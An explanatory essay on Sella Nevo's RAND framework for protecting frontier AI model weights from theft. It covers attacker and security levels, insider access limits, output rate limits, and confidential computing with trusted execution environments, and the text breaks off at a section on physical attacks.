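# Sella Nevo's case for confidential computing and hardware protection of AI model weights

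## Why model weights are worth stealing and possible to guard

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. They determine what the model can do, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer knowing. Many companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their day, therefore keep the weights secret. They mainly worry about exfiltration, the unauthorized copying of data out of a protected system.

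*Securing AI Model Weights*, from the US research organisation RAND (2024), examines what it would take to protect weights from attackers up to and including the most capable states. Sella Nevo, an information security specialist who came from Google, was its lead author, working with five co-authors. He now directs RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology. According to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), many frontier laboratories use the standard his work set.

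### What a thief gains

The first reason to guard a frontier model's weights is that they condense the computing power, data and long run of algorithmic improvements that went into training it. Nevo and his co-authors cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures are now dated, and even at the time they left out talent and infrastructure, as Nevo pointed out in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*.

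Inference, or running a trained model to get an answer, costs very little by comparison. The 2024 estimate was under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. (The estimate's conversion to $0.0065 per word should read per thousand words.) At that price, the money reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief would still need hardware, some skill in machine learning and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. Nevo called these requirements "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights.

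A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Developers can monitor how customers use a model that runs on the developer's own servers, and they train models to refuse dangerous requests. They can't monitor a stolen model running elsewhere, and a thief can remove the refusals with a little more training. Nevo told Rodriguez that the AI field had learned this from the leak of Llama, a model that Meta developed in 2023. The leak was a poor example of theft, since Meta had been giving the weights to almost anyone who asked.

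Model weights do lose value over time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original computing power. Nevo granted that obsolescence matters if the worry is economic competition between countries, though a theft might still save the thief years. It matters much less if the worry is misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

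How much danger theft adds also depends on what people can already download. In a policy brief quoted by VentureBeat, which interviewed Nevo in late 2023, Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and others wrote that evidence of extra risk from openly available weights was still quite limited. Nevo and his co-authors allow for that view. They exclude models that their developers have published, and they say the security a model needs should depend partly on whether comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. Their argument therefore covers only models that can do something valuable or dangerous that freely available ones cannot.

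### Why weights are easier to guard than other secrets

To be a sensible place to concentrate defences, weights must be defensible as well as valuable. Nevo and his co-authors make two claims about how defensible they are, and the first concerns size. Frontier weights already took up terabytes in 2024. An engineer can memorise an architecture but not a terabyte of weights, and a defender has a chance to notice or block a transfer that large. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect one such file.

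The large size of a weights file protects it better against some attacks than others. A pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes, so size is less of an obstacle to an attacker who can reach the machines and plug one in than to one who must send the file over a network. Model extraction and distillation don't require moving the file at all. In extraction, an attacker works out weights from the model's answers, and in distillation, the attacker uses the answers to train an imitation.

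The other claim is that most work with a model does not require reading its weights. People can send questions to a system that runs the model and resists attempts to copy the weights. The claim is strongest for ordinary use by customers or the developer's own staff. It is weaker for research, where people modify trained models, and weaker still when another organisation runs the model on its own premises. Commercial use is also hard to secure because customers expect a model to be online at all times, and in 2024 Nevo and his co-authors judged that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states.

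Algorithmic insights are a good test of both claims because they are valuable AI secrets that often have neither property. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, including Nevo, use the term for techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They adapted the 2024 method to these secrets with the help of 20 experts. Some insights can be explained in a few sentences, so they can leak in a brief conversation. For example, the experts said someone could have revealed the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, while chatting at a party.

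A developer can prevent a whole class of attacks by keeping weights on servers and off laptops. No similar rule works for know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads. At the highest level, the protections that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list for insights therefore include a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. This contrast supports the view that weights are easier to defend because they are large and centralised.

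It also weakens the idea that weights are always more valuable to steal than insights. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. A terrorist group would want the weights, but a state with its own large data centres might prefer the insight. Guarding weights probably helps most against attackers who could not train a frontier model themselves.

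### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of defence

Whether anyone can guard weights depends on who is trying to steal them. Nevo and his co-authors sort attacks by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each security level is the protection needed against attackers at the operational capacity with the same number.

| Level | Rough size of one operation | Example of an attacker (OC) | Example of a defence (SL) |
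|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A teenager running downloaded scripts | Multifactor authentication |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | A large ransomware group | A programme to detect insider threats |
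| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure | A state-sponsored group after commercial secrets | Vetting of investors |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure | One of the few operations that a leading state ranks highest | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret government information |

Insiders are at the same level as crime syndicates, although they have far less money and hacking skill. They already have access, and Nevo explained to Rodriguez that the two threats call for many of the same defences at a similar cost.

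The levels are cumulative, and the higher ones require redundancy, with two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Redundancy matters because strong attackers have zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. A few layers may stop an attacker who has one or two zero-days, but Nevo thought that a state might have 50 or 100.

Most countries can run operations no more capable than OC4, but the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. SL4 is therefore a defence against what those states do routinely. SL5 is defined more cautiously than the lower levels, whose systems can "likely" stop their attackers. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations in the highest category. In 2024, *Securing AI Model Weights* described SL5 as impossible to achieve at the time and said that reaching it would probably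 require help from national security agencies.

### What the experts could establish

The two scales are based on a list of 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, which range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Nevo and his co-authors included a route if they found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The experts then helped score, from 1 to 5, how likely one operation at each attacker level was to succeed by each route against an average technology company. A defence generally belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it counters. Eight routes scored 1 for every attacker up to OC3 but higher for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

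The authors interviewed 32 experts. (Their conclusion says 31, but the breakdown by profession adds up to 32.) Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies and four more had done so before. Six were government security specialists, six came from the information security industry and two studied insider threats. The experts knew the systems well, though many worked for the companies that would have to pay for the defences.

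A synthesis like this can show what informed people believed in 2024 and where they disagreed. They largely agreed about weaker attackers and about SL1 and SL2, where evidence is plentiful. They disagreed widely about state attackers. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo told Rodriguez that past breaches rule out the view that standard industry practice is enough. He also thought the latter group overstated its case, since states have sometimes badly wanted information and failed to get it.

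The scores deserve some caution. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and they reacted to tentative scores the authors had already drafted, which may have pulled opinions together. The published numbers are judgements of where opinion centred, not calculated averages. Nobody in the study built a system to one of the benchmarks and then attacked it. A company that meets the SL4 list has done what well-placed people thought necessary, but whether that would stop a state is still an empirical question. Much of the relevant evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The authors concluded that their estimates were more likely to understate the threat than exaggerate it.

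### How soon the defences are needed

Nevo told VentureBeat it was "eminently plausible" that models would have significant national security importance within two years, or by late 2025. On June 12, 2026, the US government told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government cited national security, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for every customer. The Commerce Department ended the restriction on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

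Nevo was right about the direction. The timing is harder to judge. The order came about six months after his two years ended, but a government may act well after a model becomes important, or act on a mistaken view of it. The order also dealt with who could use the models, so it isn't evidence that anyone had tried to steal the weights.

The dates matter because some of the defences take years to build. In the summary of the 2024 report, Nevo and his co-authors named eight urgent measures, most of which they thought a company could complete in about a year if it made them a priority:

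- a security plan that covers the full range of threats to the weights
- centralised storage of all copies
- fewer people with authorised access
- hardened interfaces
- insider threat programmes
- several independent layers of defence
- realistic attack exercises by outside specialists
- confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it

They wanted work to begin early on three further measures: physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, hardware that runs a model while keeping its weights inside, and completely isolated networks for training and research. The early start mattered because defences against the most capable states might take about five years to develop and deploy. Five years from the report's publication in 2024 is 2029, three years after the US government restricted access to two models on national security grounds.

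## Fewer people and narrower ways to reach the weights

Rodriguez asked Nevo for the single most important thing an AI company should do to protect its weights, and Nevo's answer combined three of the 2024 report's urgent measures. A company should first gather every copy of the weights into a system it controls. It should then cut the number of people who can read the weights in full, and finally give everyone else restricted ways of using them. Gathering the copies comes first because a company can't tell who has access to copies it has lost track of.

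### Gathering the copies

The central system, as Nevo described it to Rodriguez and Harris, has to decide who may use the weights, record every use, and block ordinary copying and pasting. Nevo and his co-authors spread this work over two security levels. At SL2, the weights stay off laptops, but researchers may still copy them from one internal server to another, provided the company either blocks copies that break its security rules or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3, the weights sit in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and no employee can simply make another copy. The machines that hold them don't run less secure applications or serve other organisations, which rules out the shared servers that cloud companies commonly rent out.

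An attacker needs only one copy of the weights, so they are only as secure as the worst-guarded copy. Large files also sometimes leak by accident. The 2024 report lists a 2023 breach in which AI researchers at Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.

Keeping model weights in one central store gives a thief fewer places to try, and because every copy contains the complete model, spreading copies around doesn't limit what a thief can take. Centralising customer records is riskier, because a company can instead split them up so that a thief who breaks into one database gets only some of them. Nevo's impression in 2024 was that AI companies were working towards centralising their weights but had not done so comprehensively. The main drawback is inconvenience, which may be why the work was unfinished.

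### How many people to trust

Nevo told Rodriguez that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies he thought took security most seriously. To show why that was too many, he imagined a chief executive who could pick out 50 employees and be 98% confident that each would not steal the weights. (He doubted that any chief executive could, given that the weights are worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that outsiders might bribe or extort the staff.) If all 50 have full read access, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is

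0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.364, or about 36%.

Nevo rounded this to 37%. With either figure, a leak is more likely than not, even though the chief executive has good reason to trust every person on the list.

The multiplication is valid only if the 50 risks are independent, and they may not be. A company that misjudges one employee because its vetting is poor has probably misjudged others too. If each person still has a 2% chance of leaking but the leakers tend to come together, the chance that nobody leaks is higher. In the extreme case, where either everyone would leak or no one would, that chance is 98%.

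Nevo also gave no time period for the 2% risk. If it is each person's risk over five years, 50 people have about an 82% chance of getting through any one year without a leak. If it is the risk in a single year, their chance of getting through two years is 13%. Hundreds of people had access in 2024, and at 2% a year, a company with 300 such employees would have had about one chance in 400 of avoiding a leak that year, so almost every company that size would have had one. Unless nearly all of those leaks went unnoticed, 2% a year is too high.

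The example makes two further simplifications. It overstates the risk by ignoring that some insiders who try to steal the weights will fail or be caught, and understates it by ignoring loyal employees whose accounts or computers an outsider takes over. Nevo and his co-authors expect that giving fewer people access will help against both disloyal insiders and outsiders who impersonate staff, since those outsiders will have fewer useful people to impersonate.

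The example is best read as an argument that risk grows with the number of people who have access, which holds for any reasonable choice of percentage. If the chief executive is 98% sure of each person, the chance of no leak is 13% with 100 people and 67% with 20, which still leaves a one-in-three chance of a leak. For a 95% chance of no leak with 20 people, the chief executive would have to be 99.7% sure of each one, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify that much confidence in a colleague.

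Twenty is also far fewer people than the work seems to need. Nevo accepted that hundreds of model developers, infrastructure engineers and interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, in some sense need access to the weights. He therefore added a third step. If most of these people can do their jobs without being able to read the weights, the company can restrict that ability to fewer people without reducing the number who work with the model.

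### Using the weights without reading them

Chatbot users already use a model's weights without being able to read them, because they get back only its answers. At SL3, Nevo and his co-authors apply the same principle to employees. Even authorised users cannot read any copy of the weights directly, and every route to every copy has at least one approved constraint. Nevo described three kinds of constraint, for different kinds of work.

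For routine work, staff can call only functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as difficult to abuse. A function for ordinary inference would accept text and return the model's next tokens or the scores it gives to possible tokens. Trusted researchers who fine-tune models (train a finished model further) would get two more functions. One sends numerical inputs forward through the model and returns the results of its last layer. The other performs backpropagation, which traces an error in the output back through the model. It takes gradients (measures of how a small change would affect the error) for the last layer and returns gradients for the inputs. Neither function returns the weights in between. Nevo thought a company might need another 50 or so such interfaces.

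Reviewers have to ask what a function would reveal if someone called it any number of times. Nevo and his co-authors give the example of code that reads a single weight by its position in the file. One call reveals almost nothing. But a one-terabyte model stored at 16 bits per weight has 500 billion weights, and a script that made a million calls a second would collect them all in under six days, even though the function never copies the file.

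Their other example is harder to spot. A loss function is a formula that scores how badly a model is doing, and training code normally reports the score as a single number. If an interface lets engineers supply any loss function and returns the result, an engineer could write a formula whose "score" is the value of the first weight, then the second, and so on. Researchers have legitimate reasons to write their own loss functions, so they would ask for this kind of flexibility.

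Some employees interviewed for the 2024 report complained about having to use predefined code. The second kind of constraint is meant for them. A researcher sends any program to a secure server, which runs it on the weights but limits how fast it returns the results. Nevo suggested 100 bits per second as a possible rate. The limit has to cover all output, because a program could encrypt the weights or disguise them as experimental results.

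He argued that this would be less painful than it sounds, since people can't meaningfully take in more than 100 bits per second. A chart saved as a 100-kilobyte picture would take more than two hours to send at that rate. The 500 data points behind the chart, at 32 bits each, would take under three minutes, and the researcher's own computer could draw the picture. The argument works for results that a person will read, but it is less convincing when one program's output is another's input, as when a researcher wants to store a model's internal signals from thousands of prompts and analyse them elsewhere. The analysis would then have to run on the secure server too, which is possible but requires building the infrastructure that Nevo said was missing.

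The third constraint covers work that needs to move large amounts of data in and out of the weights. Some interpretability research may need this, though Nevo noted that people dispute it. The researcher enters a secured room with an isolated network, works freely, and leaves without the data. Isolating the network is not enough by itself, because people can carry things in and out. Nevo told Rodriguez that a $180 USB cable can hide a device that lets an attacker control a computer wirelessly. SL3 already calls for routine sweeps of the premises for unauthorised devices, for example every month, and SL4 bans devices near the machines.

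### What an output limit can guarantee

Unlike reviewed functions, output limits don't depend on a reviewer catching every trick in the code. If a thief needs a billion bits, for example, and the limit lets out only a million, the theft fails however clever the program is.

The weak point is the assumption that a thief needs the full file, which Nevo warned against when he discussed model extraction. Models stored at 4 bits per weight instead of 16 work reasonably well and are a quarter of the size. Many frontier models are also a "mixture of experts", in which only some parts of the model are active for any given answer. Nevo suggested that a thief with a specific use in mind might need only one part in eight. Together, the two savings reduce the data by a factor of 32.

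The table applies these savings to a one-terabyte model. Only the limit of 100 bits per second comes from Nevo; the others are illustrative. The calculations, which are also not his, assume that a thief uses the entire allowance, day and night, to send out weights.

| Output limit | Share of the weights per year | Time to take the full model (1 TB) | Time to take a 4-bit copy (250 GB) | Time to take an eighth of a 4-bit copy (31 GB) |
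|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second, one account | 0.04% | 2,500 years | 630 years | 79 years |
| 100 bits per second, each of 50 accounts | 2% | 51 years | 13 years | 19 months |
| 400 KB per hour in total | 0.35% | 285 years | 71 years | 9 years |
| 1 GB per month, each of 50 accounts | 60% | 20 months | 5 months | 19 days |
| 5% of the weights per year in total | 5% | 20 years | 5 years | 7.5 months |

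The last column is probably too pessimistic. The experts in such a model usually share other layers, and different tokens use different experts, so a thief who stole an eighth of the weights would not always have a working model. But nobody knows how far people will be able to compress models, and a company that sets its limit by the size of the full file is assuming that compression won't improve much.

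A limit on the total taken by all accounts is safer than a limit on each account, though it makes colleagues compete for the same allowance. If each account is limited to a gigabyte a month, one researcher could take only 1.2% of the weights in a year, but an attacker who controlled 50 accounts could take more than half. To keep the total under 1% a year, the company would have to limit each of the 50 to about 17 megabytes a month.

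Delaying a theft helps the defender even when the limit doesn't prevent it. A transfer that takes years gives the defender more chances to detect it. And if the computing power needed to match a model keeps halving every eight months, after five years a rival could train an equivalent with less than a hundredth of the original amount. The delay helps much less against someone who wants to misuse a dangerous model and is willing to wait.

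At SL4, Nevo and his co-authors want hardware to enforce the limit. They no longer trust software assurances or general-purpose hardware at critical points, because a state may know of enough undisclosed flaws to take over the machine that counts outgoing data. A separate device on the only cable out of the system would keep counting even if that machine were compromised.

Such a device suits storage and much research, but makes it difficult to sell access to a model. The last limit in the table, 5% a year, comes to about 12,700 bits per second shared among all users, or roughly 800 tokens per second if each token takes 16 bits. That would support 16 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens per second each. Nevo put ChatGPT's output in 2024 at 100 billion bits per day or more, for over 100 million daily users. That is about 90 times the limit, and adds up to the size of the one-terabyte model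 every 80 days.

A limit on output becomes more practical as models grow, because a fixed percentage of a larger file allows more text through while users' answers stay the same length. It becomes less practical as the number of users grows, and Nevo said he was very uncertain which would grow faster. For a popular commercial model in 2024, a limit low enough to make it mathematically impossible to send out the weights would also have prevented the company from serving most of its customers.

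A limit on data volume does not solve the problem of distillation either, because imitating a model on one narrow task may take far less data than any version of the weights contains. Nevo noted that such attempts had had some success. SL3 therefore also restricts how many answers one set of credentials can obtain, although he pointed out that an attacker might pose as millions of users.

### Where the experts disagreed

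The experts whom Nevo and his co-authors consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights and about output limits. Some strongly asserted that weights cannot be secure unless a company aggressively cuts the number of people with access, for instance to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The debate over output limits was also heated. Some experts thought the limits would be incredibly useful for preventing theft and would hardly interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm that work.

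In response to the dispute over how many people should have access to the weights, Nevo and his coauthors argue that better interfaces ease the trade-off between security and productivity. If researchers can run experiments without being able to copy the weights, the company no longer has to choose between trusting them with the weights and going without their work.

This is a good answer for people whose jobs fit a set of reviewed functions. For those who need to run their own code, it depends on output limits, the other measure the experts disagreed about. Someone who thinks output limits are unworkable therefore has little reason to believe that the number of people with access can fall to the low tens without serious damage to research.

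Some of the disagreement about output limits may come from people picturing different systems. On the figures above, a limit for a research team of 50 can be tight enough to matter and still leave room for most results that a person would read, but the same limit would make a public service unworkable. The figures don't show how much research would suffer in practice. A company could find out by imposing a limit on one team for a few months and counting the experiments the team had to abandon.

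### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stood in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not states. The newspaper got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

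Anthropic disputed how the paper characterised the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. An outsider can learn something about a company's security from its publications and former staff, but would struggle to establish how many people can read the weights or what a particular internal function returns. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether the number of people with access has fallen from the hundreds Nevo spoke of in 2024 to dozens. "Just below SL3" could mean that a company still gives too many employees read access, or that it has fixed this and lacks something else on the list.

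According to Faisal, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 put sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its current safeguards, along with state attackers who use chains of new software flaws. Anthropic also said that no frontier developer had good enough security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that it was investing heavily to get there. Those insiders may be more skilled than the disgruntled employees SL3 is supposed to stop, so the admission doesn't prove that Anthropic falls short of that level. Still, more than two years after Nevo's interview, a leading developer was not claiming to be safe from sophisticated insiders.

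Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser and one of the experts consulted for the 2024 report, told the *Financial Times* that AI companies could do much more and that governments should require it. In its account of the ratings, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) warned that doing more could place a heavy burden on the companies.

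## Confidential computing: keeping weights encrypted while in use

Restricted interfaces control what people can ask a server to do with the weights. They don't help if an attacker takes over the server itself, because a server running a model normally holds the weights in memory in readable form. Ordinary encryption protects the weights while they cross a network or sit on a disk, but an attacker inside the system can wait until the owner decrypts them for use and copy them then. Nevo told Rodriguez that the vast majority of systems had this weakness in 2024.

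One way to close the gap is homomorphic encryption, a mathematical technique for computing on data without decrypting it. Nevo called its overheads huge and said it did not yet work with large networks. A year later, in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), Pattern Labs and Anthropic still judged it too immature for running AI models at the necessary scale and speed.

Confidential computing is the practical alternative. The machine decrypts the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the chip that the hardware isolates from the rest of the system. Even the operating system, which can normally read all of a computer's memory, can't read the memory inside it. The phrase "encrypted in use" slightly overstates the protection, because the chip still computes on decrypted weights, but far fewer people and programs can access them.

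### From encrypted file to answer

Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, and Anthropic describe a reference design that works roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the finished weights and puts them in storage. The decryption key goes into a key management system, a service that uses keys on request under set rules.
2. A program on the server starts the TEE, loads the inference program into it and passes in the encrypted weights.
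3. The hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the inference program and signs it, together with a temporary public key from inside the TEE. This signed statement is the attestation.
4. The key management system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. The rest of the server relays the message but can't read it.
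5. The program inside the TEE decrypts the weights and loads the model.
6. A user's question enters the TEE, the model runs, and the answer comes out.

Only the last step repeats for each question. Users can also encrypt their questions so that only the TEE can read them, which is why much of the commercial interest in the technology is in protecting customers' privacy rather than the weights.

Large models run mostly on accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which are separate from a server's main processor. A TEE on the main processor alone would leave the weights readable in the accelerator's memory. The better solution is an accelerator with its own TEE. Engineers can instead attach an ordinary accelerator to the main processor's TEE, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight", because the weights then travel between the two chips unencrypted.

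### Three conditions for protecting weights

Nevo and his co-authors include confidential computing in SL4, their level of defence against routine operations by leading states. Since people use the technology for many purposes, they set three conditions for using it to protect weights:

- The TEE has protections against physical attacks.
- The TEE generates the key that encrypts the weights, and the key exists nowhere else.
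- The TEE runs only signed code that the developer has specified in advance and had audited. That code outputs the model's response and nothing else, so neither the weights nor the key can leave.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by computing in a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). The definition does not cover who might open the case, where the key came from or what the program outputs, so a product can fail on all three and still qualify.

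Nvidia's H100, the only GPU with a TEE in 2024, did not meet the condition on physical attacks, which Nvidia had not designed it to resist. Buyers could easily miss this. RAND's later guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, repeats without comment a digital-asset company's claim that such hardware is "tamper-proof against physical access".

The reference design above fails the condition on keys if the key management system is outside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account at a cloud company could find the encrypted weights, change the rules for who may use the key, and decrypt them without accessing the TEE. They conclude that Nevo and his co-authors' condition effectively requires a key management system inside the TEE. Such a system is difficult to build, partly because some TEEs have no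 permanent storage for a key.

The least visible problem is a flaw in the approved program that leaks the weights. Attestation would still be valid, because it shows which program is running but not whether that program is safe. Auditors also read the source code, but the chip runs a compiled version, and an attacker who controls the computer that compiles it can add code the auditors never saw. One remedy is for several parties to compile the program separately and check that the results are identical. The developer must also revoke old versions' access to the key, or an attacker can run a version with a known flaw, pass attestation and exploit the flaw.

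### How ready it was in 2024

The 2024 report describes the readiness of confidential computing in three ways that seem to conflict. The summary lists it among the urgent priorities for AI companies "today", while noting that it is harder to implement than the others. The SL4 benchmark includes it "when available". The discussion of expert opinion calls it feasible in the near term but "not production-ready".

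The three are consistent if "urgent" means that companies should start work at once. The authors said that most, but not all, of the urgent measures were feasible within about a year. In his interview, Nevo also said that hardware companies like Nvidia should improve their support for the technology and that AI companies should prioritize deploying it. But no AI company could have met the condition on physical attacks in 2024, because the only suitable GPU lacked the protection. A company could have used the H100 to make theft harder for remote hackers and cloud administrators, but the technology still needed development to provide the protection that SL4 calls for.

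Confidential computing was one of only two subjects on which Nevo and his co-authors reported "overwhelming agreement" among their experts. Many raised it independently, and probably without prompting, since the interviews began with open questions about threats and priorities. This is good evidence that specialists in different jobs saw the same gap and favoured the same way of closing it. It is much weaker evidence of how well the technology protects weights on GPUs, because the first GPU to support it had only just come out and few people could have used it at scale.

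Agreement may also have been easier because confidential computing places little burden on AI companies' own staff. The most disputed measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that experts expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Confidential computing mostly creates work for chip makers and infrastructure engineers, and researchers would notice it less than a cap on their output.

### What a working TEE leaves exposed

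Nevo was enthusiastic about confidential computing but told Rodriguez that people sometimes treated it as a complete solution. He listed several threats besides physical attacks that it does not stop.

Someone who tampers with a chip before delivery can undermine the isolation and the attestation. The people who set up the system and decide which code to sign could approve a program that leaks the weights. Confidential computing can reduce the number of insiders a company has to trust, but it doesn't eliminate the insider problem.

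TEEs also need extra protection against side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as its timing or power use. A thief may need only the key from these traces, and a 256-bit key is about 30 billion times smaller than a one-terabyte file of weights. Nevo and his co-authors say many people consider it infeasible to leak a whole set of weights this way because side channels carry so little data. The thief would still need a copy of the encrypted file, which companies may guard less carefully because it looks useless without the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that a thief could take the encrypted file now and keep it until someone finds a way to decrypt it.

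The remaining threats don't involve breaking into the TEE. An attacker with stolen credentials can misuse the model through the permitted interface, or use its answers to imitate it (distillation) or work out its weights (extraction). Nevo pointed out that distillation is a standard technique and that many openly available models come from closed ones. The imitation is usually worse than the original, though he noted that training on another model's answers sometimes improves results.

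Extraction is more speculative. Researchers, including some from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had recovered one layer of OpenAI models through the company's public interface, but in 2024 Nevo knew of no one who had extracted a whole frontier model. The experts he and his co-authors consulted held views ranging from extraction being very easy to it being obviously infeasible.

Nevo's reason for caution was an old mobile phone standard. It used a function meant to stop anyone from working out a phone's secret key from the function's outputs. Attackers first needed 50,000 to 70,000 queries to find the key, but after some years of research they needed only eight. Nobody designs neural networks to resist this kind of analysis. But a phone's key is tiny compared with the weights of a frontier model, and Nevo accepted that this was a real difference.

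The best argument that a thief can't extract a model's weights from its outputs is that the weights contain trillions of bits and the outputs contain far fewer. To test this, Nevo estimated that ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits a day. He suggested that an attacker posing as millions of users, and sending, for example, a tenth of all queries, might collect enough output in a couple of months.

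A tenth of the traffic would be 10 billion bits a day. For a one-terabyte model, that would match the size of an eighth of a 4-bit copy in 25 days, a complete 4-bit copy in 200 days, and the original file in more than two years. Nevo's estimate of a couple of months therefore holds only if a thief needs just a small part of the model. Even then, it overstates how fast a thief could work, because ordinary text is predictable and a thousand bits of it contain far fewer than a thousand bits of new information about the weights. The volume of output doesn't rule out extraction from a popular chatbot, but this calculation is not evidence that anyone knows how to do it, and Nevo said he didn't know whether it was possible.

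A TEE doesn't change any of this, because it is meant to let the answers out. Nevo and his co-authors propose separate defences, such as limiting queries and making small random changes to the model's outputs, but regard them as less reliable than most of their other measures.

### Support on newer chips

Nvidia's GPUs appeared to be the only accelerators with on-chip confidential computing at the start of 2026, according to the blogger elsiejang1's survey of public documentation in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

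| Accelerator | Support around the start of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | TEE on the chip; controls access to its memory but does not encrypt it; no support for large-scale training |
| Nvidia Blackwell | TEE on the chip; also encrypts traffic between GPUs that share a model |
| AMD Instinct | No TEE on the chip; can be attached to the main processor's TEE |
| Google TPU v7 | Secure start-up, but no memory encryption on the chip |
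| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | No memory encryption on the chip; Amazon's servers isolate workloads and check the software before decrypting weights |

Google DeepMind's safety framework of May 2024 listed TPUs with confidential computing as part of its highest security level. Seventeen months later, a Google representative told elsiejang1 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. The Google row may now be out of date, because *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced new confidential computing features across Google Cloud's hardware in June 2026.

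The gaps matter because AI companies use several kinds of chips. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon, Google and Nvidia hardware. If it puts the same weights on all of them, a thief can target the least secure. Anthropic could restrict its most sensitive models to chips with TEEs, but it would then have fewer chips to run them on.

Nevo expected the overheads to be "pretty minor" once the infrastructure existed. That is a reasonable expectation for a model that fits on one chip, because the weights enter the TEE once, when the server starts, and the traffic after that is mostly short pieces of text. A frontier model is spread over many chips that constantly exchange data, so much more data has to be encrypted. elsiejang1 advises policymakers to ask vendors how large a workload their hardware can handle with acceptable performance.

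### Products and designs

The software was still immature in 2025. When researchers at Stanford's Hazy Research lab wanted to protect a conversation all the way from a laptop to a model on an H100, they found that "no off-the-shelf code existed" and built a prototype (*Mind the Trust Gap*, 2025).

Commercial versions now exist. Cohere, an AI developer, sells a service that runs models inside a TEE covering a whole virtual machine. An independent service run by Intel checks the attestation, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for companies that want to run a developer's secret model on their own premises. The model arrives encrypted, and a key-release service unlocks it only after checking the attestation. The architecture shows that the basic sequence has become a standard design, but it does not by itself meet the condition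 that the key should exist only inside the TEE.

It is harder to tell what the leading developers do with their own weights. Anthropic's 2025 work with Pattern Labs is a set of design principles, which Irregular presented as the result of a research collaboration, not as a description of a running system. It also covers only inference, so the weights may still be unencrypted during training. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sensibly omits some details to avoid revealing too much to attackers about its current protections, so outsiders can't check whether the company has deployed the design. A forum post, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds built on such technology by mid-2027, which implies that neither had done so when it was posted.

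### Physical attacks

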